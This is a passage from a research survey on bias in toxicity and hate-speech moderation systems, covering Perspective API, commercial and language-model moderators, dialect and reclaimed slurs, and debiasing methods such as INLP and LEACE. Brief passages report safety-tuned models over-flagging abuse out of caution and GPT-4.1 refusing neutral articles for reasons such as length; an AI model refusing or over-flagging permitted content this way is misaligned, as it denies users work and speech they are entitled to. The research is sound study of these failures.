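Real comments often contain more than one clue to the same group, and changing just one can produce nonsense. Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, gives an example in which a single swap turns a statue of Christ in a church into a statue of Vishnu in a church. Lohia's method finds all the listed words in a text and changes them separately and in combination, so that "She is going to church" also yields "He is going to temple". A grammar checker and language models then filter out unrealistic results.

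Lohia measured the *flip rate*, the share of texts for which at least one altered version gets a different label. On Jigsaw's toxicity comments, a logistic regression had a flip rate of 3.1% with single swaps and 4.4% with combined ones. For nationality, the rate rose from 2.4% to 5.6%. Some increase was almost certain because the combined method tries all the single swaps and more. Still, the result shows that single swaps miss some texts whose label depends on the group.

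Lohia then retrained the classifier with the flipped versions added under their original labels. The flip rate for combined swaps fell from 4.55% to 2.77%, while accuracy dropped by about 3%.

Both figures are hard to interpret because the word lists pair "god" with "devil", "police" with "civilian" and "depression" with "cheerfulness", and these swaps change what a comment says. The version of the method used for retraining also replaces some words that explain the classifier's decision with their opposites. In Lohia's example, "polite white man" becomes "rude black woman" and the altered text keeps the old label, although a toxicity classifier should react to "rude". Some of the flips may therefore have been correct, and training the classifier to avoid them may be one reason it became less accurate.

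### Commercial moderation services

Since 2017, Jigsaw has offered toxicity scores to other websites through Perspective API, a free service. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, including comments at the *New York Times*. Other companies sell similar services. Jigsaw published its early failures and a remedy, so later services could have avoided the same failures.

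Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested whether they had. Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million queries to five services, using four collections of text in which people had labelled about half the items hateful or toxic. The table shows results for two of these collections. Civil Comments contains real comments, in which the hostility is mostly explicit. ToxiGen contains statements about social groups, many of them written by a language model, in which the hostility is often only implied. The last column shows the share of sampled false alarms that the researchers attributed to an identity term in an otherwise neutral sentence.

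| Service | FPR, Civil Comments | Toxic comments missed, Civil Comments | FPR, ToxiGen | Hateful statements missed, ToxiGen | False alarms due to an identity term alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% | 20% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% | 15% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% | 6% |

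Perspective had the fewest false alarms, and identity terms alone caused few of them, which suggests that Jigsaw's later work had some effect. But it missed three-quarters of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, partly because of its threshold. Its AUC on ToxiGen was 82.9%, the second best of the five, so with a lower threshold it would have caught more hate but raised more false alarms.

Google's separate text moderation service was the worst case. ToxiGen has 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people. The service flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 of the harmless ones.

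The researchers also ran a swap test with 34 identity terms, partly on the templates from Dixon and colleagues. They subtracted the score for a marginalised group's term from the score for the dominant group's and, unlike Garg and colleagues, kept the sign, so a negative number means that the marginalised group's term raised the score. The results for LGBTQIA+ terms were negative for every service and every set of sentences. The average for "gay" was −0.24, a much smaller difference than the 0.96 between "gay" and "straight" in the earlier example, which came from a single pair of sentences. Terms for women and Black people had small effects, and Latino terms often lowered the score. The swaps changed the scores from OpenAI's service least.

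The two kinds of test give different results for Google's service. It raised many false alarms over statements about Muslims, yet swapping in Muslim terms hardly changed its scores. *Lost in Moderation* suggests that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the false alarms. The service may also have reacted to almost any mention of religion, since "christians", "hindu" and "mormon" were among the words that contributed most to its errors. In that case, swapping one religion for another would make little difference to its scores.

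The false-alarm figures depend on the labels in the four collections. Two of the researchers read a sample of 928 false alarms and thought some of the texts were hateful after all, including 13% of Perspective's. The researchers also used each service's highest relevant category score, which gives a service with many categories more chances to raise a false alarm.

The services may have changed since 2024, and outsiders can't easily find out how. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* describes how researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, although Jigsaw had published no list of changes to Perspective. Jigsaw also never fully documented the raters or data sources, so researchers could measure a bias in the scores but could not trace its cause the way Dixon and colleagues had with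 the Wikipedia comments.

Perspective API will remain active until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but its errors may persist in language models trained on text it helped filter. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 29 papers that used its scores to filter training text for language models. Wherever Perspective gave a harmless passage about gay people a high score, the filter would have removed that passage, leaving the model with fewer neutral uses of the word "gay" to learn from. This is the same kind of shortage that caused Perspective's errors.

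### Language models as moderators

Many platforms now use large language models for part of their content moderation. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models are often too slow and expensive to check every post, so platforms tend to reserve them for unclear cases that a smaller classifier passes on. If the smaller classifier gives a harmless sentence a high toxicity score, the sentence may never reach the language model.

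Language models also differ in how readily they report abuse. Kath and colleagues cite research on four models, all now old. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, which were trained to follow instructions, reported too little abuse, while Llama 2 Chat and GPT-3.5, whose post-training also used human preferences, reported too much. The researchers who compared them suspect that safety training taught the second pair to err on the side of caution.

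Newer evidence on neutral text is reassuring but indirect. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) ran 3,121 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as religion, race and abortion through OpenAI's moderation service and asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat them. The systems flagged or refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the articles. Many of the refusals had nothing to do with the subject. In the first run, 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals gave the text's length as the reason. The study also found unannounced changes over time. In August 2025, for example, GPT-4.1's refusals of content about Israel rose sharply.

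*Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined twelve datasets into a test of 46,781 texts, in which models had to identify whether a text was biased and against whom. The test includes harmless sentences that mention a group, so a model can't do well just by flagging identity terms. Fine-tuned smaller models did well overall, but performance still varied between groups, and all approaches had trouble with texts aimed at more than one group.

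The most direct test of recent models is by Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. In September 2026, they gave four inexpensive models, DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the sentences in HateCheck, a public test of hate speech detection. It has 421 templates that exist in identical form for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these templates, 325 are hateful and 96 are not. For each group, Wang and Song calculated the *excess error*,

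excess = the model's error rate for the group − its average error rate for the other six groups on the same templates.

Across all of HateCheck, the models seemed to raise more false alarms about some groups than others. Most of that difference vanished on the matched templates, because it came mainly from reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of a group use among themselves in a friendly way), which HateCheck includes only for certain groups. These four models therefore don't seem to repeat the old mistake with "gay", at least in simple sentences. But with only 96 harmless templates, each sentence changes the false alarm rate by about one percentage point, so the test could easily miss a small gap. HateCheck is also several years old, and the models may have trained on it.

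In the same experiment, some models also made the opposite error, missing hateful statements more often when they were about women. Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful statements (9.8%) when they were about women, compared with about 1.5% for the other groups, a gap of 8.3 points. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) does not reveal these gaps, as it was above 0.95 for all four models.

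Wang and Song also asked the models to explain their answers. Hy4 did not count "I really can't stand women like you" as hate speech, but it did when the same sentence named any other group. In 22 of the 30 templates they compared for Hy4, the model described the sentence about women as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status when explaining its answer for at least one other group. Such explanations don't necessarily reveal how a model reached its answer, but the pattern is consistent enough to suggest that Hy4 applied a stricter test before counting sentences about women as hateful.

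When Wang and Song repeated the test with HateCheck's definition of hate speech in the prompt, the gap for women stayed about the same, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. One model also missed more hate than before against immigrants, a group the definition doesn't mention.

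## Do moderation systems misread dialect and reclaimed slurs?

A moderation system can treat groups unequally because of how their members write, even when a post names no group. In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) showed that Perspective API gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. In hiring tests, language models also linked this dialect with less prestigious jobs.

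### Two studies of tweets

Researchers comparing dialects on a large scale need a way to tell which dialect a tweet is in. Sap and colleagues used a statistical model from 2016, as did *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019). The model's developers matched tweets sent from known locations with census figures on the racial make-up of each neighbourhood. The model learned which words were typical of each group's neighbourhoods, and it estimates how much of a tweet's language fits each group.

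Sap and colleagues applied it to two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. The more a tweet's language resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35). They then trained a neural network on each collection and tested it on held-out tweets.

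| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First collection: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| First collection: non-offensive tweets called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second collection: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Second collection: non-abusive tweets called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second collection: abusive, hateful or spam tweets passed as normal | 4.2% | 30.5% |

In the first collection, the classifier was more accurate on African American English even though its false positive rate was five times as high. This is possible because very few of these tweets lacked the "offensive" label. False positives count toward the total error rate, which was 5.7%, and the false positive rate was 46.3%, so at most 0.057/0.463, or about 12%, of the tweets in this dialect were labeled non-offensive.

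The 46.3% comes from tweets collected by searching for terms from a lexicon of hate speech, so it doesn't apply to ordinary tweets. On a much larger general collection, the same classifier gave tweets in African American English an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. For tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey, Sap and colleagues found an average of 20.0% for the 374 African American users and 13.5% for the 3,184 white users. One would expect a smaller gap here, because many African Americans don't tweet in the dialect.

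Davidson and colleagues trained simple classifiers on five datasets and ran them on 1.1 million tweets from users whose language was mostly Black-aligned and 14.5 million from users whose language was mostly white-aligned. One classifier labeled 17.3% of the Black-aligned tweets and 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets offensive, and another labeled 17.8% and 8.0% abusive. Only one of the eleven comparisons showed a significantly higher rate for white-aligned tweets, and it was for a "racism" label that the classifier hardly ever used.

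These are rates of flagging, not false positive rates, because nobody had judged whether the tweets were really abusive. Black-aligned tweets might simply contain more of the words that the classifiers had learned to flag. A variant of the n-word that many Black speakers use casually appeared in about 2.25% of them, compared with 0.15% of white-aligned tweets, and the b-word in 1.7% and 0.5%. Multiplying these shares by how often the first classifier called such tweets offensive gives

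(0.0225 × 0.418 − 0.0015 × 0.347) + (0.017 × 0.988 − 0.005 × 0.991) ≈ 0.021.

So the two words account for about 2 of the 10.8 percentage points between the groups. The rest must come from other features of the tweets, which could include real differences in hostility. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and also warn that the dialect model may rely on words that the classifiers treat as abusive.

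Ghimire (2025) found the same pattern in *How AI Fails* as in the 2019 classifiers. Toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, scored text in African American English 1.8 times as toxic on average as text in Standard American English.

### When the labels are biased too

Biased labels can hide a classifier's bias in moderation, as they can in hiring. If the people who label the test data misread a dialect, the classifier's errors look like correct answers.

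Testing a classifier for equality of odds can give the wrong result when the raters' labels are biased against a dialect. Suppose there are 100 tweets in each of two dialects, with 10 abusive tweets in each. Raters label all 20 abusive tweets correctly, but they also label 30 harmless tweets in the first dialect as abusive. Measured against these labels, a classifier that copies the raters perfectly has a false positive rate of 0 and a true positive rate of 1 for both dialects. It satisfies equality of odds even though it flags a third of the 90 harmless tweets in the first dialect. A better classifier that flags only the 20 abusive tweets would fail the test, because it would seem to catch 10 of 40 abusive tweets in the first dialect and 10 of 10 in the second.

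Sap and colleagues tested whether raters' judgements depend on what they know about a tweet's dialect. They collected five ratings of each of 1,351 tweets from three separate groups of online workers. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw its estimated dialect and was told to treat this as a sign of the writer's race. The third was told to consider the writer's likely race. For tweets in African American English, the first group said the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of its answers, compared with 33.1% for the second group and 30.1% for the third.

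The experiment shows that labels change with the instructions, but not which labels are right. The researchers point out that workers who were told the dialect may have understood the tweets better, or may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Three-quarters of the participants were white. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that a 2022 study found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

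Researchers made the problem worse by using Perspective API's scores in place of human labels. Hartmann and colleagues describe classifiers that were trained on Perspective's scores and then did well on benchmarks that Perspective had also labelled. Copying Perspective's errors about dialect would raise a classifier's score on those benchmarks.

The same errors can affect language models during training. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which quality and toxicity filters disproportionately removed African American English from training text, leaving it in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets. It also cites a study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training. The reward models were about 4% less accurate on average on text in this dialect, and often gave the standard version a higher score.

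### Asking members of the group

Reclaimed slurs are even harder to classify, because the same word can be an attack or a sign of affection. HateCheck includes "We fought hard for queer rights" as a harmless example, alongside hateful sentences that use "queer" as an insult. Sabadin and colleagues report that in the original 2021 test, four systems correctly labeled only about 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs as harmless. The same systems handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, so strong language alone can't explain the failures.

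One way to get better labels is to ask people whom the slur targets. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) did this in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* with 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (a slur against gay men) and the b-word. They recruited 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities, mainly through organisations for AI researchers. Each person judged posts containing a slur that their own community had reclaimed. The questions included whether the use was derogatory, what kind of reclamation it showed if the writer belonged to the group, and whether a moderation system should report the post.

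The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Researchers usually consider 0.80 high. The table also compares the raters with Perspective API. Its last two columns show the average difference between the share of raters who wanted a post reported and Perspective's score for an attack on someone's identity.

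| Slur | α, all questions | α, whether the use is reclaimed | Difference from Perspective, writer in the group | Difference from Perspective, writer outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Some of the disagreement came from missing context. Two raters read a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" differently because only one took it as a reference to Beyoncé. Other disagreements were about which group a slur belonged to. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging to gay men who are not trans. Chance and colleagues conclude that group membership alone does not ensure reliable labels, and that developers should keep such disagreements in the data.

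However, a low alpha can exaggerate disagreement when most answers are the same. If 95% of all answers are "report", two random answers will differ only 9.5% of the time, so raters who agree on 91% of comparisons have an alpha of about 0.05. This may explain the alpha of −0.06 for the n-word when raters imagined a writer from outside the group.

The comparison with Perspective is clearest for the n-word. Perspective scored every post containing it at 0.40 or higher, which was close to the raters' view if the writer was an outsider but far from it if the writer was Black, a difference Perspective could not detect because it received only the text. The exact gaps between its scores and the raters' judgments are less informative, because they treat the scores as probabilities. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw scaled the scores to an artificial dataset that was half toxic, so a score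 of 0.40 doesn't mean that 40% of people would object.

### Policies written into the prompt

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective API at the end of 2026, so platforms that use it have to replace it before then. Jigsaw says in its notice that it will not help customers move to another service, and it stopped accepting requests for access or higher usage limits in February. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can still study them.

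Many possible successors to older classifiers are language models that read a moderation policy written in ordinary words. ShieldGemma, a Google model, receives a post and a rule, such as a ban on hate speech, and estimates the probability that the post breaks the rule. Changing the policy requires only new wording, whereas an older classifier would need new training data. But the model still has to interpret the rule, and whoever writes the prompt now chooses the definition.

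Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight such systems and Perspective API on the same 300 posts. Four were built for moderation: ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation. The others were general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat. The researchers compared each system's answer with the raters' majority view on whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. Their measure was Cohen's kappa,

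κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of posts on which the system and the majority agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance.

WildGuard shows how kappa can fall below zero. The raters considered about 59% of the posts reclaimed. WildGuard flagged all of these and agreed with the majority on only 37% of posts overall, which implies that it flagged about 96% of everything. Then

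p_e = 0.96 × 0.41 + 0.04 × 0.59 ≈ 0.417,

and kappa is (0.37 − 0.417)/0.583, or about −0.08. Across all three slurs, the systems' kappas ran from −0.10 to 0.30. They were highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where only Llama 3 was above zero, at 0.04. Systems built for moderation did no better as a class than general-purpose models.

The researchers then tried to correct the systems by changing the prompt. They added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language does not break it. The model's F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain of any system. F1 combines *precision*, the share of posts called reclaimed that really are, with *recall*, the share of reclaimed posts that the system finds:

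F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

But the extra sentence also lowered the estimated probability of a violation for derogatory posts, by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. The gap between the two averages widened slightly, so the sentence may have helped the model distinguish them a little. Most of the improvement could still come from lower estimates for all posts. A system that labelled every post as reclaimed would have a precision of 0.59, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.74, which is higher than ShieldGemma's F1 after the change.

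For the general-purpose models, the researchers added definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" to the prompt. This improved F1 for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. The models' original explanations had cited features of the posts, such as emoji and hashtags. With the definitions added, the models began to use words from them, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", in their explanations.

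#### How much the test can show

With only 100 posts per slur, the estimated differences between individual systems are imprecise. The ranking of the slurs has a more serious problem, because the systems did worst where the raters agreed least. The raters agreed no more often than expected by chance on whether the n-word was reclaimed. A majority vote among people who disagree that much depends heavily on luck, and even an excellent reader might not match it. The low kappas for the n-word are therefore weak evidence that the systems classify Black users' language less accurately than other groups' language, although that remains possible.

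The raters and the models also had different instructions. When judging reclamation, raters were told to assume that the writer belonged to the group. The longer prompt for the general-purpose models included this assumption, but the basic prompt did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from telling the models about the writer rather than from the definitions. Platforms usually don't know whether a writer belongs to the group, and Chance and colleagues oppose having software guess because that would support surveillance.

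Three of the moderation systems did not directly label posts as derogatory, so Chance and Chang counted a post as "derogatory" if WildGuard or Llama Guard flagged it, or if ShieldGemma's estimate exceeded 0.5. WildGuard's developers designed it mainly to detect harmful requests to chatbots, so its total failure on social media posts is weak evidence of how well it does that job. The failure would still matter to a platform that used WildGuard to moderate posts.

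The test used language models from 2024 or earlier, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may do better, but reclaimed slurs still caused false alarms in Wang and Song's September 2026 test.

Explanations from affected communities can give a model context, as fixed definitions do. In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Sultana and colleagues (2026) worked with 22 members of Hindu and Chakma minorities in Bangladesh to collect 132 examples of insensitive speech, with explanations of why each one hurts. Their tool finds relevant explanations and adds them to GPT-4's prompt, and its responses were more accurate about context than GPT-4's alone. The study concerns insults that outsiders overlook, so it does not show whether the method would protect reclaimed slurs.

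### Do real users lose their posts?

The studies above measure classifiers' scores, not what platforms do with them. The same is true of a well-known 2021 study, described by Sabadin and colleagues, in which a toxicity service rated the accounts of many prominent American drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists. According to that study, drag queens often trade mock insults as a friendly way of preparing for real hostility.

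Evidence about actual removals is more limited. Chance and colleagues cite earlier research in which Black, trans and gender-queer users experienced disproportionate removals and hidden restrictions on their posts. Some of this evidence comes from users' own reports, which can't show whether software, a human moderator or another user's complaint caused the removal. One person interviewed by Chance and colleagues said that Facebook had removed their Marketplace account because their profile contained the word "trans", but a user can't verify the reason. A better test would use a platform's own records to compare how often similar posts in different dialects are removed and how often appeals succeed.

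Counts of removed posts also leave out some of the harm. People who expect a filter to misread them may avoid a word or disguise it with asterisks, so their posts stay online but are worded differently than they would have liked.

Most of this research predates recent changes in how platforms moderate content. Hartmann and colleagues report that platforms have cut moderation staff and loosened their rules since 2024. The looser rules could reduce wrongful removals, but the staff cuts could leave more of the software's mistakes uncorrected.

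### Over-flagging and missed abuse

A platform could protect more harmless posts by raising its threshold, but it would then miss more abuse. Suppose a post has probability p of being abusive, and let H be the harm of removing a harmless post and M the harm of leaving an abusive one up. Removal does less expected harm when

p × M > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (H + M).

If removing a harmless post is as bad as missing an abusive one, the platform should remove posts whose probability of being abusive is above 0.5. If missing abuse is four times as bad, the threshold should be 0.2.

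A single threshold works only if the classifier's probabilities are right for every group. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.5 to posts in Standard American English that are abusive half the time, and the same score to posts in African American English that are abusive a quarter of the time. A threshold of 0.5 then applies a stricter standard to the second group. Raising the threshold for everyone would restore some of that group's harmless posts, but it would also leave up more abuse, and Davidson and colleagues point out that the groups whose posts are misclassified are often the targets of that abuse.

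The harm from missed abuse can be extreme. Sabadin and colleagues cite an assessment commissioned by Facebook, which concluded that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. They also cite Amnesty International's finding that Meta's moderation failed to respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. Both cases involved languages that moderation systems served poorly, as well as wider failures by the company, so they don't show how much harm would result from treating English dialects more leniently.

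Sabadin and colleagues argue that over-flagging and missed abuse share a cause, which is that systems classify messages by their words instead of by what the messages do. If so, interpreting messages more accurately could reduce both errors, while moving the threshold only reduces one by increasing the other. They tested five open systems in eleven languages on pairs of harmful and harmless messages with similar wording. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system separated the two less well than a native speaker. One system made both kinds of error most often in the same language.

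That fits their argument but does not prove it, because nobody has yet built and tested a system that judges messages by what they do. Two of the three researchers also work for a vendor, Tuteliq. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew.

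## Which methods reduce the bias, and what do they cost?

Developers can try to reduce bias at any stage from the training data to the final decision. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) uses the common division into *pre-processing*, which changes the training data, *in-processing*, which adds a fairness requirement to the training objective, and *post-processing*, which adjusts the output of a finished model. With language models, developers can also change the internal representation or the prompt.

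| Where the method acts | Examples | What the developer needs | Does it use people's group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Deleting proxies, adding harmless comments that name a group | Control of the training examples | Only to find the proxies |
| Training objective | Counterfactual logit pairing, adversarial training | The ability to retrain the model | In training, as group labels or a list of words to swap |
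| Internal representation | Concept erasure, affine editing | Access to the model's internal numbers | Only in labelled examples used to set up the method |
| Prompt | Anti-bias instructions, removing names | Control of the prompt | No |
| Decision threshold | A separate cutoff for each group | Scores and true outcomes for each group | Yes, for setup and for every decision |

Methods that don't use demographic labels may still need them for testing, because nobody can calculate the gap in true positive rates between men and women without knowing which applicants are women.

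Deleting words from the training data reduces bias only if the deletion is thorough. Baksi and colleagues found that a few remaining comments containing a word such as "gay" were enough to give a network with no pretraining the same bias as a pretrained one. Adversarial training instead trains a second network to predict gender from the classifier's internal representation, and penalizes the classifier when the prediction is right. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) call this approach notoriously hard to train, and cite earlier work in which the attribute seemed well hidden but newly trained classifiers could often still extract it.

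### Erasing gender from the representation

Ravfogel and colleagues proposed a method that leaves the pretrained model alone and edits the list of numbers x that it produces for each text. They first train a linear classifier to predict gender from x. If w is its list of weights, scaled to length 1, the classifier's score is w · x, and they remove the part of x that the score depends on:

x′ = x − (w · x) w.

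The new score is w · x − (w · x)(w · w) = 0 for every text. The points with a score of zero form the classifier's *nullspace*, so the researchers call the method *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP).

Suppose two numbers represent each biography, w is (0.6, 0.8), and a positive score means "woman". A biography at (2, 1) scores 2, and one at (1, −2) scores −1. Subtracting 2w moves the first to (0.8, −0.6), and adding w moves the second to (1.6, −1.2). Both now score 0 but remain different points, and an occupation classifier can use that difference.

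Each text is represented by hundreds of numbers, so a new classifier can usually find another direction that predicts gender. The researchers therefore repeat the procedure, 300 times for BERT. In each round, they train the gender classifier on one randomly chosen occupation, because gender might otherwise remain detectable within an occupation such as nursing even when it is undetectable in the whole dataset. Finally, they retrain the occupation classifier on what is left.

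They tested INLP on the biographies from *Bias in Bios*, with names and pronouns left in.

| | Bag of words | Word embeddings | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before → after | 78.2% → 80.1% | 78.1% → 73.0% | 80.9% → 75.2% |
| Typical TPR gap (root mean square) | 0.203 → 0.124 | 0.184 → 0.089 | 0.184 → 0.095 |
| Correlation between gap and share of women | 0.89 → 0.67 | 0.90 → 0.43 | 0.88 → 0.47 |

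INLP roughly halved the gap for embeddings and BERT but lowered accuracy by five to six points. For embeddings, it also weakened the correlation between the gap and the share of women far more than scrubbing had in 2019, when the correlation was still 0.71. The remaining gap, typically nine percentage points, is still large.

Later researchers found that removing hundreds of directions was unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that removing one direction, the line between the two groups' averages, hid gender in word embeddings about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed other information less. The method in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* also needed to remove only a few dimensions. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) then gave a formula for the smallest change to a representation that provably stops every linear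 classifier from detecting a concept.

LEACE relies on a simple condition. If the average representation is the same for women and men, no linear classifier trained in the usual way (by minimising a convex loss, as logistic regression does) can do better than ignoring the text. The formula is

x′ = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ),

where μ is the average over all texts, Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together, and P projects onto the direction that separates the two groups after rescaling. The formula combines three steps:

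1. Subtract the average and *whiten* the result, which means rescaling it so that every direction has the same spread and no two directions are correlated.
2. Remove the direction between the two groups' averages.
3. Undo the whitening and add the average back.

In a simple example, two uncorrelated numbers represent each biography, with overall averages of 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 1. Women's biographies average (1, 0.5) and men's average (−1, −0.5). Whitening divides the first number by 2 and the second by 1, so the women's average becomes (0.5, 0.5), and the direction to remove is (1, 1). A biography at (3, −0.5) becomes (1.5, −0.5). Removing its component along (1, 1) leaves (1, −1), and undoing the whitening gives (2, −1). The same steps move both groups' averages to (0, 0).

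On the occupation task, Belrose and colleagues measured a typical TPR gap of 0.084 after erasure, but the gap rose to 0.158 when they refitted the occupation classifier to the erased representations. INLP's 0.095 for BERT also comes from a retrained classifier, so its more destructive approach may have left less for a new classifier to use. Orgad and colleagues saw a similar rebound when they retrained the final layer of a model they had debiased by balancing its data. An employer who updates a classifier after erasure should therefore measure the gap again.

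### What linear erasure leaves behind

Equal averages hide gender from a linear classifier but not necessarily from a neural network. Suppose the women's biographies lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the men's at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so logistic regression learns nothing about gender. But multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, and a neural network can learn to do that.

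When Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network was still right 85.0% of the time. Another kind of nonlinear classifier did no better than chance, so one classifier's failure to recover gender does not prove that the information is gone. To address this problem, *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses a neural network to find the information to remove.

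Linear traces of gender can also survive within each occupation. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if a two-way task is associated with the attribute, erasure across the whole dataset must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the attribute detectable within the task's categories. For example, suppose a dataset contains only nurses and surgeons, and 80% of the women but only 20% of the men are nurses. If a linear score based on the erased representation has the same average for women and men within each occupation, n for nurses and s for surgeons, then women average 0.8n + 0.2s overall and men average 0.2n + 0.8s. Erasure makes these overall averages equal, so n = s and the score can't separate nurses from surgeons. A score that does separate them must therefore have different averages for women and men in at least one occupation.

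This matters for hiring because a TPR gap compares women and men within one occupation. He et al. propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each category of the task. On chest X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy lost with ordinary LEACE and left about as much information within each category as ordinary LEACE did. They tested it only on images, and it needs examples labelled with both the task and the attribute.

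Erasure lowers accuracy more when the demographic group and the label are more strongly associated. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a classifier to tell happy tweets from sad ones and varied the share of happy tweets written in African American English. When the share was 50%, INLP reduced the TPR gap between dialects from 0.19 to 0.16, and accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. When it was 80%, the gap fell from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Some of that lost accuracy was not worth keeping, because a program that looked only at dialect would have been right about 80% of the time on this data.

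### Telling a model not to discriminate

An employer who uses a commercial language model can't edit its representations but can easily add an instruction against bias to the prompt. Studies from 2023 by Tamkin and colleagues and by Veldanda and colleagues found that such instructions work. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether they still work when the prompt resembles a real hiring task.

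The experiment used 111 real résumés from the information technology category of a public collection, with only the names and pronouns changed. Each model decided whether to interview the applicant, answering either with only "yes" or "no" or after a sentence or two of reasoning. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement of fairness principles. The simple prompts contained little about the employer. The realistic ones added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from the careers page of Meta, General Motors or Palantir. Some prompts also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

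In the simple version, race gaps were under 2 percentage points in all four open models. With Meta's details added, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed race gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". Asking for reasoning removed these gaps, but telling the models to be highly selective brought them back. The largest gap was about 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points for a single instruction. Every gap favoured Black applicants over white ones or women over men, and the gender gaps were generally smaller. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was responsible, but deleting it made little difference.

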